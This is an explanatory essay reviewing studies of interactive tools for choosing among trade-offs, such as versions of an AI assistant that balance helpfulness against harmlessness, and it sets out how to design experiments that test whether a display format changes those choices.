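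The workers trusted Active-MoSH more than the other methods. The researchers also tried to measure confidence from behaviour, by dividing the round in which a good option first appeared by the total number of rounds. They reasoned that confident people stop soon after seeing a good option. But this score also rises when good options take longer to appear. Someone who sees a good option in round 2 and stops in round 4 scores 0.5, while someone who first sees one in round 9 and stops in round 10 scores 0.9. The average was 0.80 with the search beyond the limits and 0.62 without it, which could mean that people were more confident or that good options appeared later.

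The researchers told workers what to aim for, such as high realism or an equal balance. The experiment therefore shows how well people reached an assigned balance, not which balance they would have chosen. Assigning a goal makes success easier to measure, but it excludes people without a settled goal, whose choices a tool might influence most.

Chen and colleagues also had one expert plan radiation treatment for three past cervical cancer cases, with half an hour for each search. In one case, the approved plan covered 95.6% of the tumour and gave the bladder a dose of 457.8 centigrays. With Active-MoSH, the expert found a plan with 96.0% coverage and a dose of 436.2. With pairwise comparisons, the expert's best plan had 89.0% coverage and a dose of 556.3, which is worse on both measures. Unless the other four objectives compensate, the expert reached the front with Active-MoSH and missed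 it with pairwise comparisons. This doesn't show whether a tool changes which point on the front people choose.

### Inferring priorities from what people move

Some tools infer users' priorities from their actions instead of asking about them. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (Song, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes software that arranges virtual windows around someone wearing a mixed-reality headset. The software balances five objectives, including neck strain and how well each window matches nearby objects. If the user moves a music player next to their phone, the software infers that they care about matching windows to objects and rearranges the other windows accordingly.

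The software sorts the objectives into three tiers and gives each tier complete priority over those below it, which can exaggerate a small adjustment. For example, if a developer moved from A to B and a similar program put harmlessness alone in the top tier, strict priority would lead to C. Song and colleagues limit this problem by selecting the layout closest to what the user did. Their formula for detecting priorities has the opposite sign from their explanation, so as printed it would give an objective more priority when the user made it worse. This is probably an error in the paper rather than in the software.

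In a study, 12 people had to move fewer windows with the software than when they arranged everything by hand or used a version without priorities. Ratings of the overall experience did not differ significantly, although 12 people are too few to rule out a difference. In one of the two tasks, participants could arrange the windows as they liked, which is closer to a real choice than working towards an assigned goal. But the software can only recognise reasons that correspond to its five objectives, so if someone moves a window to hide it from a stranger, it will attribute the move to one of those objectives instead.

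### A visual aid for negotiating with an AI

A tool can also show what another party might accept. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people played a tenant negotiating a lease with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that played the landlord. They negotiated one, three, five or seven issues at a time, such as the rent or which utilities it covered. Each issue had seven possible outcomes, and the tenant and landlord each had a private table of the points each outcome was worth.

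The visual aid showed the issues as rows and their outcomes as columns. It coloured an outcome brighter green if it was good for the tenant and the landlord seemed likely to accept it. The software estimated the likelihood of acceptance from the landlord's offers. It first gave an outcome the landlord had just proposed a likelihood of 0.8 if the landlord was behaving consistently, neighbouring outcomes 0.4 and all others 0.1, and then adjusted these values.

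Without those adjustments, if all seven outcomes start out equally likely and the landlord proposes the fourth, its probability rises to 40%. If the landlord repeats the offer, the probability rises to 64%, and outcomes more than one step away fall to 1% each. A landlord who keeps repeating an offer could therefore make it look like the only realistic outcome. The software offers some protection because it doesn't highlight outcomes that are poor for the tenant, but Parmar and Silpasuwanchai did not test it against a landlord trying to exploit the software.

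Without the aid, people's scores were stable up to three issues, then fell by about one standard deviation from three to five issues and again from five to seven. With the aid, scores did not fall significantly, and the combined score of tenant and landlord was higher. Agreements were 12.4 points closer to the Pareto front with the aid than without it when there were seven issues, but only 0.09 points closer when there was one. This suggests that a visual aid matters more when there are more objectives to keep track of.

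However, everyone negotiated without the aid first. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai argue that people who had seen it could not have gone back to negotiating as if they hadn't. That is a reasonable concern, but with this fixed order, practice could explain some of the improvement, particularly if practice helps most in complicated negotiations.

Some of the reported results are also unreliable. The paper states in one place that the aid shortened conversations and in others that it lengthened them. In its summary of the statistical tests, all the figures for confidence are identical to those for time pressure, so at least one set is probably a copying error. As in the study of magazine covers, the researchers rather than the participants decided what each outcome was worth, so a higher score meant more skilful trading.

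### Stating wishes in words

ParetoChat uses a language model to turn a request such as "find something faster" into weights, targets or limits. A separate program then searches for an option, and the language model explains the result. Ceyhan, who works at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, tested ParetoChat with a simulated user and demonstrated it on past company data.

An example in the paper has 14 delivery plans, which differ in total cost and average delivery time. When the user asked for an equal balance, ParetoChat gave each objective a weight of 50% and suggested a plan costing €9,000 with an average time of 36 minutes. On the paper's figures, this plan scored 0.171, where lower is better, and a plan costing €14,000 with an average time of 35 minutes scored 0.172. The scores depend on the range of values across the whole list, including dominated plans, such as one that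 costs €101,000 when another offers the same delivery time for €100,000. Without the dominated plans, the two scores are exactly tied, so the plan that the user saw first and compared the next ones with owed its lead to plans that should have been irrelevant.

The user then asked for a delivery time of around 30 minutes. ParetoChat suggested a plan that took 34 minutes and cost €25,000, although a plan that took exactly 30 minutes existed for €100,000. Ceyhan attributes this suggestion to the user's earlier request for balance. It may have been a good guess about what the user wanted, but the user never learned that 30 minutes was possible or what it would cost.

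A request in ordinary words can also leave out how much of one objective to give up for a gain in another. In the demonstration with past courier data, one request was for a solution between two extremes. The table shows all seven solutions found for a set of 349 orders, sorted by delivery delay. The last column compares each solution with the one above it.

| Total delivery delay (minutes) | Total travel to pickups (minutes) | Extra delay per minute of travel saved |
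|---|---|---|
| 144 | 381 | |
| 158 | 350 | 0.5 |
| 166 | 340 | 0.8 |
| 177 | 329 | 1.0 |
| 204 | 314 | 1.8 |
| 230 | 307 | 3.7 |
| 368 | 286 | 6.6 |

The extremes were the first and last rows, and ParetoChat returned the solution with 177 minutes of delay. That solution is 55% of the way between the extremes in travel time but only 15% of the way in delay. A manager could use either objective to define the middle, and one who meant the middle in delay would have expected about 256 minutes. Ceyhan recommends showing users how the software has translated their request so that they can correct the translation.

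The larger test used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a simulated user. A hidden formula scored each option according to the user's preferences, and the model received the score only after seeing the option. It examined about 5 to 7 options on average with ParetoChat, compared with 9 to 25 with the reference-point method and NIMBUS. Its final choices with ParetoChat were sometimes as good as with the other two methods, but they were the worst of the three on every type of problem when the formula gave less value to each further improvement.

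The simulated user missed the best option partly because it stopped early. On problems with three objectives and a simple weighted sum as the hidden formula, it found the best option in only 1 of 30 runs. After Ceyhan instructed it to make at least 15 attempts, it did so in 9 of 30 runs with the same tool and preferences. A simulated user is a poor substitute for a manager who gets tired or changes their mind, so the test measures ParetoChat's ability to find good options more than what people would choose with it.

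### Where people start and stop

Ceyhan cites a 1997 paper by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius for two reasons to doubt that a person's final choice reflects their true preference. People may stop at an option that is good enough (*satisficing*), and their preferences may change as they learn what is possible. Both can make the result *path dependent*, meaning it depends on where the search starts and the order in which options appear.

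Suppose a developer will accept any version with at least 75% helpfulness and 80% harmlessness. A tool that starts at A shows a version that meets both requirements, so the developer stops there. A tool that starts at C shows one that isn't helpful enough, so the developer moves along the front to B and stops. The developer chooses a different version depending on where the tool starts, though both versions meet the requirements.

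*Loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer will give up one point of one objective only for at least 1.5 points of the other. A developer who starts at A stays there, because moving to B loses 10 points and gains 10. A developer who starts at B stays for the same reason. A developer who starts at C moves to B, because the move gains 10 points and loses only 5, and stops there.

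The NAUTILUS family of methods starts from a point worse than the options on the front, so people don't have to accept losses. For A, B and C, that point could be 70% helpfulness and 80% harmlessness, the lowest score on each objective. Each step improves both objectives or leaves one unchanged, until the user reaches the front. The order of the steps still matters. Moving first to 80% on both rules out C but keeps A and B available, while moving first to 75% helpfulness and 85% harmlessness leaves only B. Users can avoid getting stuck with options they don't want only if they can see what each step would rule out and can go back.

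Designers set the starting position of many simple controls. On the slider for the four versions, the result changes from C to B at 1/3 and from B to A at 1/2. If users move the handle by a random amount, up to 0.2 in either direction, the starting position has a large effect on which version they get.

| Starting weight on helpfulness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 29% | 71% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 42% | 8% |

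People with firm preferences would move the handle further, so these figures exaggerate the effect for them. But the middle of a slider isn't necessarily neutral, and it may have attracted some users in the recidivism study by Yu and colleagues. A designer could instead leave the handle off the track until the user clicks, although users would then have to choose without guidance.

A new customer may reasonably treat a slider's default setting as advice, since a company that has tested an assistant on millions of requests may know more than the customer about which setting works well. The default is less useful as advice if the company chose it to reduce complaints or costs, and the customer usually can't tell from the slider whether it did.

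None of the five projects followed customers of a released AI product that let them set the balance between objectives. ParetoChat is the closest to ordinary business use, because Just Eat Takeaway's dispatch system already runs on weights or priorities that the company can set differently for each market. But one manager's setting affects many couriers and customers, unlike a personal slider. Records from a product with personal controls would show how many people kept the default, but not why. They may agree with the setting, trust the company or never have noticed the slider.

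## How to test whether a display changes choices

To test whether a display changes choices, a researcher could randomly assign people to see the four versions of the assistant in a text description, a table, a bar chart or a scatterplot, ask everyone to pick a version, and compare the choice shares across displays. Product records can't replace this experiment. Even if they show that customers who use a scatterplot choose more cautious settings than customers who use a table, the scatterplot may not be the cause, because cautious customers may be more likely to open it. Random assignment rules out that explanation because people don't choose which display they see.

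### Making the displays comparable

The four displays must first give readers the same information. The researcher can check this by showing each one to a few people outside the main experiment and asking them to write down all eight scores. If their readings of C's harmlessness from the scatterplot range from 93% to 97%, the researcher should print the scores beside the points. An unlabelled plot may also be worth testing, since developers often see plots without printed scores, but any difference in choices between it and the table could come from the lost precision.

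Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, propose a more formal check. They assign higher rewards to better decisions, then calculate the reward a perfectly rational reader would expect with each display. A display's *information loss* is how far its reward falls short of the most informative display's, as a share of the reward that the most informative display adds. In their example, someone decides whether to salt a car park before a cold night. The average forecast is always 5°C and only the uncertainty around it varies, so a display that shows just the average has an information loss of 100%.

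Even when a display's information loss is zero, people may not be able to recover what it leaves out. Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on bus arrival times in which one display showed only the average predicted time. Each forecast had a different average, so a rational reader who knew all the forecasts could infer the rest of the forecast from it, but an ordinary participant probably couldn't. A chart that omitted harmlessness would also lose nothing for a rational reader who had memorised the four versions, because they could identify A, for example, as the only one with 90% helpfulness. Asking people to write down the scores would reveal the problem.

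The researcher also needs several variants of each format. The bars can be grouped by version or by objective, the text can mention either objective first, and the scatterplot can have either objective on the horizontal axis. With only one variant of each, the experiment compares a particular chart with a particular paragraph rather than the formats in general. Suppose the share of people choosing a given option has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across variants of the same format. With three variants per format, that variation alone gives the estimated difference between two formats a standard error of about 3.3 points, however many people take part.

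A researcher can measure exchange rates by varying the scores. For example, they could change only B's harmlessness, leaving A unchanged and B's helpfulness at 80%. At 85%, B offers 5 more points of harmlessness for 10 fewer points of helpfulness, so only people who would give up at least two points of helpfulness for one of harmlessness should choose it. At 90% the required rate falls to one, and at 95% to two thirds. The level at which half the group chooses B gives the median person's exchange rate. Gaba and colleagues adapted a similar method from perception research, where experimenters strengthen or weaken a stimulus to find the smallest difference people notice. They varied how unequally a model treated men and women to find the point at which people stopped accepting it.

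The researcher should also randomise the versions' letters and order, because people may favour whatever comes first or is called "A". Since D can act as a decoy for B, the researcher could leave D out of half the lists.

### When the researcher assigns the weights

In one task, the researcher decides how much each objective is worth. For example, participants could earn 6 cents for each point of helpfulness and 4 cents for each point of harmlessness in the version they pick, with $7.50 subtracted from the total. This gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6. Version A pays $1.10, B 90 cents, C 50 cents and D 40 cents, so any choice other than A is an error with a known cost.

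*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that an experiment can show that people decide badly only if it gives them enough information to work out the best decision. Telling participants that "helpfulness matters somewhat more" would not be enough, because they may each guess at a different goal, and a choice that looks like a mistake may be right for the goal that someone had in mind. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's decisions with AI assistance, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

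Hullman and colleagues also recommend scoring decisions by the same rule that determines participants' pay. Counting only correct choices would treat B and D as equally wrong, although B costs the participant 20 cents and D costs 70.

Wu and colleagues' *rational-agent benchmark* puts these earnings on a scale. The bottom is what a rational person would earn without seeing the display. If the letters are random, that person can only pick blindly, and earns 72.5 cents on average. The top is the $1.10 the same person would earn by using the display perfectly. The difference, 37.5 cents, is the *value of information*. If the table group averages $1.04 and the scatterplot group 95 cents, they have gained 84% and 60% of that value.

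Results can look much better when the scale doesn't start at the score people would get without using the display. A's weighted score is 86 and the average of all four versions is 82.25, so people who picked blindly would reach, on average, 96% of the best possible score. Wu and colleagues found this problem in the bus experiment, whose researchers had reported that half of the decisions made with one kind of dot plot were above 95% of optimal. Someone who ignored the display and always left at the best fixed time would have reached between 90% and 96%, depending on the scenario.

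The benchmark also shows how much people gain by looking at the display. At one cent per point of the weighted score, people would earn about 82 cents without looking and 86 cents with perfect use of the display, which is less than 5% more. Wu and colleagues suggest subtracting from the payment an amount that nearly everyone would earn anyway. In the example, the $7.50 deduction and the higher rate per point raise the gain from perfect use to 52%.

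Wu and colleagues distinguish two causes of low earnings. *Belief loss* occurs when people fail to tell different cases apart, and *optimisation loss* occurs when they fail to make good use of what they have learned. Asking people to estimate what each version would pay can help separate the two. If every estimate is 20 cents too low but the order is right, people have taken in the differences between versions. If they give A and B the same estimate whichever is better, they have missed the difference.

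In an experiment that Wu and colleagues reanalysed, people used charts to decide whether to hire a player for a fantasy sports team. Their decisions made nearly full use of the information they had taken in, but their estimates of the chance that the team would score higher with the player were much worse. Correcting for systematic errors improved these estimates considerably, which suggests that people had understood much of what the charts showed but struggled to express it as a probability.

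The benchmark works only if the right answer varies. If everyone saw the same list once, with A always first, a rational person who knew the set-up would choose A without looking, so the top and bottom of the scale would be equal. Researchers also can't learn from assigned weights what balance people would choose for themselves, so the experiment needs another task to measure that.

### When people use their own values

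In the own-value task, participants pick the version they would want their company to release. A, B and C can each be the right choice for somebody, so the researcher cannot count any of these choices as an error. The main result is how much the share of participants choosing each version changes between displays.

The researcher can also count inconsistent choices. Choosing D is inconsistent if the participant cares only about the two scores. So is choosing B over A when B refuses 87% of harmful requests, but A over B when B refuses 90% and nothing else has changed. If such reversals are more common with the scatterplot than with the table, the scatterplot makes choices less reliable, whatever people value.

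A display that makes people respond more strongly to an objective is not necessarily better. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study of election forecasts in which the researchers prefer displays that make people's decision to vote depend more on how close the race is. But the participants' payment doesn't make voting more worthwhile in a close race. Likewise, a scatterplot that leads people to give harmlessness more weight could either correct a mistake in their choices or introduce one.

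Dimara and colleagues compared choices with stated priorities, which is a compromise between the two tasks, but a display can change the priorities too. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* describes a way to study this. Participants choose between options whose attributes the researchers vary, then report how much weight they think they gave each attribute. The researchers also estimate the weights from the choices. Doing this with different displays could show whether a format changes the weights people act on without changing the weights they report.

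Using both tasks can help explain a shift in choices. Suppose people with the scatterplot choose B more often than people with the table when they use their own values. If the scatterplot also leads them to choose B when the payment makes A best, they are probably misjudging the scores. If it doesn't, it becomes more likely that the scatterplot changed how they weigh the objectives. However, people may calculate carefully when they earn money for each point and go by the look of the chart when they don't. The own-value task should come first, because the payment rule could teach people how to weigh the objectives.

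### Reading an exchange rate from choices

A *logit choice model* converts people's choices into exchange rates. It extends the reward-model formula for two answers to any number of options. (Chen and colleagues used a version of it for rankings.) To compare the table with the scatterplot, let F be 0 for the table and 1 for the scatterplot:

U = (β_h + γ_h F) · h + (β_s + γ_s F) · s

P(version j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_A) + e^(U_B) + e^(U_C) + e^(U_D))

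Here h and s are a version's helpfulness and harmlessness scores in percentage points. The β coefficients measure how strongly each score affects choices when people see the table. The γ coefficients, called the *format interaction*, measure how much those effects change when people see the scatterplot instead. The exchange rate is how many points of helpfulness can be given up for one point of harmlessness without changing U. It equals the harmlessness coefficient divided by the helpfulness coefficient.

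Suppose the researcher estimates β_h = 0.20 and β_s = 0.16. The exchange rate with the table is 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8, so people will give up 0.8 points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness. If the scatterplot has γ_h = −0.04 and γ_s = 0.04, its coefficients are 0.16 and 0.20, and the rate rises to 1.25. The bar chart has its own γ coefficients, −0.10 and −0.08 in this example.

| Display | Helpfulness coefficient | Harmlessness coefficient | Exchange rate | A | B | C | D |
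|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 50% | 34% | 10% | 6% |
| Scatterplot | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 28% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Bar chart | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 38% | 31% | 17% | 13% |

The scatterplot changes the exchange rate, and B replaces A as the most popular version. The bar chart keeps the table's exchange rate of 0.8 but halves both coefficients, so people choose less predictably. Compared with the table, A's share falls by 12 points and D's more than doubles. A researcher who compared only A's share, or only checked whether the γ coefficients differed from zero, could mistake this noise for a change in priorities, so the test should compare exchange rates.

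The model also assumes that every point on an objective is equally valuable, so it would miss a display that makes the step from 90% to 95% harmlessness look bigger. Adding a curved term for harmlessness would allow for that. The model also assumes that the ratio of A's share to B's doesn't depend on which other versions are on the list, so it can't account for decoy effects. The researcher can test this second assumption with the lists that leave out D.

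A single exchange rate can also hide disagreement. If half the group would give up almost no helpfulness and the other half would give up a lot, the average describes neither half. A *mixed logit* model lets the coefficients vary from person to person, but each participant has to make several choices.

### How many people to recruit

The required sample depends mostly on the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are A's choice shares with two displays. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

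n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between 50% and 42% requires 7.84 × 0.4936 / 0.0064, or about 605 people per group. In their first experiment, Gaba and colleagues found shares of 49.8% for text and 34.8% for bar charts, a difference that requires about 167 people per group to detect.

Using the smaller number would be risky because their second experiment found almost no difference. An experiment with 167 people per group would detect a true difference of 8 points only about 31% of the time. The observed difference would have to be at least 10.7 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true difference by at least a third.

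Other aims need larger samples:

- **Comparing every pair of displays.** Four displays make six pairs. Dividing the 5% level by six to limit false alarms raises the requirement from 605 to about 934 people per group. The researcher can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance, such as table against scatterplot.
- **Finding out who is affected.** Suppose the scatterplot lowers A's share from 50% to 42% among first-time buyers and has no effect on engineers. Detecting that difference between the two populations takes about 1,220 people in each of the four combinations, or nearly 4,900 altogether.
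- **Showing that a display makes little difference.** A non-significant result isn't enough, since the sample may have been too small. To show that the difference is less than 5 points either way when there is truly none, the researcher needs about 1,713 people per group if A's share is near 50%.

These formulas cover choice shares. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an experiment before running it, which also works for exchange rates. The researcher can generate artificial choices from the coefficients in the table above, fit the model to them, and count how often the analysis detects a difference between 0.8 and 1.25.

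### One display or several for each person

In a *between-person* design, each participant sees only one format. This resembles ordinary use, where a buyer sees one dashboard and doesn't know that another could have shown the same scores differently. But comparing the groups reveals only the net shift in choices, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

In a *within-person* design, each participant chooses with two or more formats, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in taste. Suppose 14% of people would choose A only with the table and 6% only with the scatterplot. Detecting this 8-point difference takes about 240 people in total, instead of 1,210. However, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a format effect. They may also guess what the researcher is testing. If they learn from the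 table that D is dominated, they will also avoid it on the scatterplot. The researcher can check for this carry-over with a separate analysis of only the first choices, but that again needs a large sample.

In an earlier study by Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues, a few people used two interactive methods for choosing among trade-offs, and the results were not statistically significant. In *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties* (2024), they instead had 164 students each use one of three methods, which avoided tiring the students and left time for more questions. But each method had a separate session, with 64, 44 and 56 students, so any other difference between the sessions could have affected the results. Assigning people individually to a display within the same session avoids this problem.

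Asking each person to make several choices adds information, but less than asking more people would. Suppose the correlation between one person's choices is 0.4. Twelve choices by one person then give about as much information as 2.2 choices by different people, so 272 people per group could replace the 605. With 48 choices each, the study would still need 250 per group. The analysis must allow for this correlation, because treating each choice as if it came from a different person overstates certainty. Gaba and colleagues' second experiment overstated certainty by treating resamples as separate people. A long series of choices can also encourage shortcuts that nobody would use for a single purchase.

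### Comprehension questions and exclusions

After participants have made choices based on their own values, the researcher can ask them which version refuses 90% of harmful requests, which one beats D on both scores, and how much helpfulness would be lost by moving from A to B. Asking these questions first would teach people to notice dominance and exchange rates, and could remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Dimara and colleagues tested comprehension before the choices, which suits a study of how displays compare once people know how to use them.

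Excluding everyone who answers wrongly can make the display appear to affect choices when it doesn't. Suppose 30% of people read charts poorly, and 20% of them choose C, compared with 40% of everyone else, whichever display they see. C's share is then 34% in every group. If wrong answers lead to excluding a third of the poor chart readers from the table group and all of them from the scatterplot group, C's share among those left is about 36% with the table and 40% with the scatterplot. It is safer to exclude people only for failing checks taken before random assignment, and to analyse everyone who passes.

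Gaba and colleagues excluded anyone who failed one of six attention checks. In four of these, participants had to choose the higher-paying of two equally fair models. This is a sensible way to catch careless participants, but a similar check with D and B would exclude people for a mistake the display may have caused.

*Preregistration* means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan should state the main comparison, the exclusion rules, the statistical model and when recruitment will stop. This matters most when an experiment measures many things. Afsar and colleagues compared their three methods on 30 measures and found 13 significant differences. Chance alone would produce about 1.5 if the methods were identical, so some of the differences are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones. The choice of measure can also change which display ranks first. In the original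 analysis of the bus experiment, a dot plot ranked first on how well people did in their last trial. Wu and colleagues, who couldn't reproduce the original figures exactly, used expected earnings over all trials instead and found that text displays ranked first in every scenario.

### Watching how people choose

*Process measures* record what people do while they decide, which choice shares don't reveal. Eye tracking can show whether people look at harmlessness first, how long they spend on it, and whether they compare versions on one objective at a time or read about each version in turn. If the scatterplot increases both the time people spend on harmlessness and the share who choose C, attention is a plausible explanation, but this isn't proof because people also look longer at what they already consider important. Morii and colleagues used eye tracking to study choices from coloured tables.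 Eye tracking usually requires people to come to a laboratory, which tends to keep samples too small to detect a shift of 8 points.

Online experiments can use a second task instead. *Understanding the Role of Visualizations on Decision Making* describes a study in which people made choices while a second task occupied the part of working memory that holds words and sounds. If the second task made choices from the text description much worse but hardly affected choices from the scatterplot, readers of the text must have been relying on that part of memory. The method shows how a display helps or burdens people, but someone doing two tasks at once may choose differently from a buyer who can concentrate.

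Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. In Afsar and colleagues' experiment, students who used a NAUTILUS method took the longest, averaging 966 seconds, compared with 844 for NIMBUS and 813 for the reference-point method. Yet they reported the least tiredness, at 2.95 out of 7, compared with 4.34 and 4.25 for the other two groups. The times also include answering the questionnaire, so they don't measure how long the students spent choosing.

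### Testing whether a choice lasts

A format effect matters less if people would change their minds the next day. To find out, the researcher can invite participants back after a few weeks and show half of them the same format and half a different one. The first half is needed because people change their answers even when the display stays the same. If 20% choose differently when they see the same format again and 30% do when the format changes, the change of format accounts for about 10 percentage points of the switching.

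New letters and slightly different scores make it harder for people to repeat an answer from memory. A longer delay also reduces the effect of memory, but it gives people more time to change their views for good reasons, such as news that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice. The researcher should also check who did not return, since people who found the scatterplot confusing may be less willing to take part again.

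Retesting can show that a choice is stable, but a stable choice may still depend on the display.

### Choices with real consequences

In the own-value task, a participant who picks C faces no consequences, even if they would hate using it. Researchers could make the choice matter by giving participants the version they picked to use for a month. They could then see how many ask to switch, and whether this happens more often after choices made with one display than with another.

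This exposes people to the consequences for helpfulness but not to those for harmlessness. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests will get about 10 poor answers from A and 20 from B, but if they never send a harmful request, they won't notice that A refuses fewer of them. People who picked B will therefore have more reason to switch than people who picked A, even if B was the better choice given how much they care about harm to others. Judging displays by people's satisfaction after a month would favour displays that steer people towards helpfulness.

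A company that sells the assistant could run a larger test by randomly showing new customers the table or the scatterplot when they set it up. These customers would have their own money and work at stake, and wouldn't need to know which display the company was studying. The results should include everyone who saw either display, even those who gave up before choosing, because a confusing chart might drive away the least confident people. If each business makes one decision as a team, the sample size is the number of businesses, and it would be hard to find 605 businesses for each display.

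Such a test also affects people who never agreed to take part. If one display leads more customers to choose A, the assistant will answer more harmful requests, and the people harmed may have no connection to the company or its customers. The company could reduce this risk by offering only versions that meet a strict minimum for harmlessness. But the test would then cover a narrower range of balances, and a display might have its largest effect on choices outside that range.
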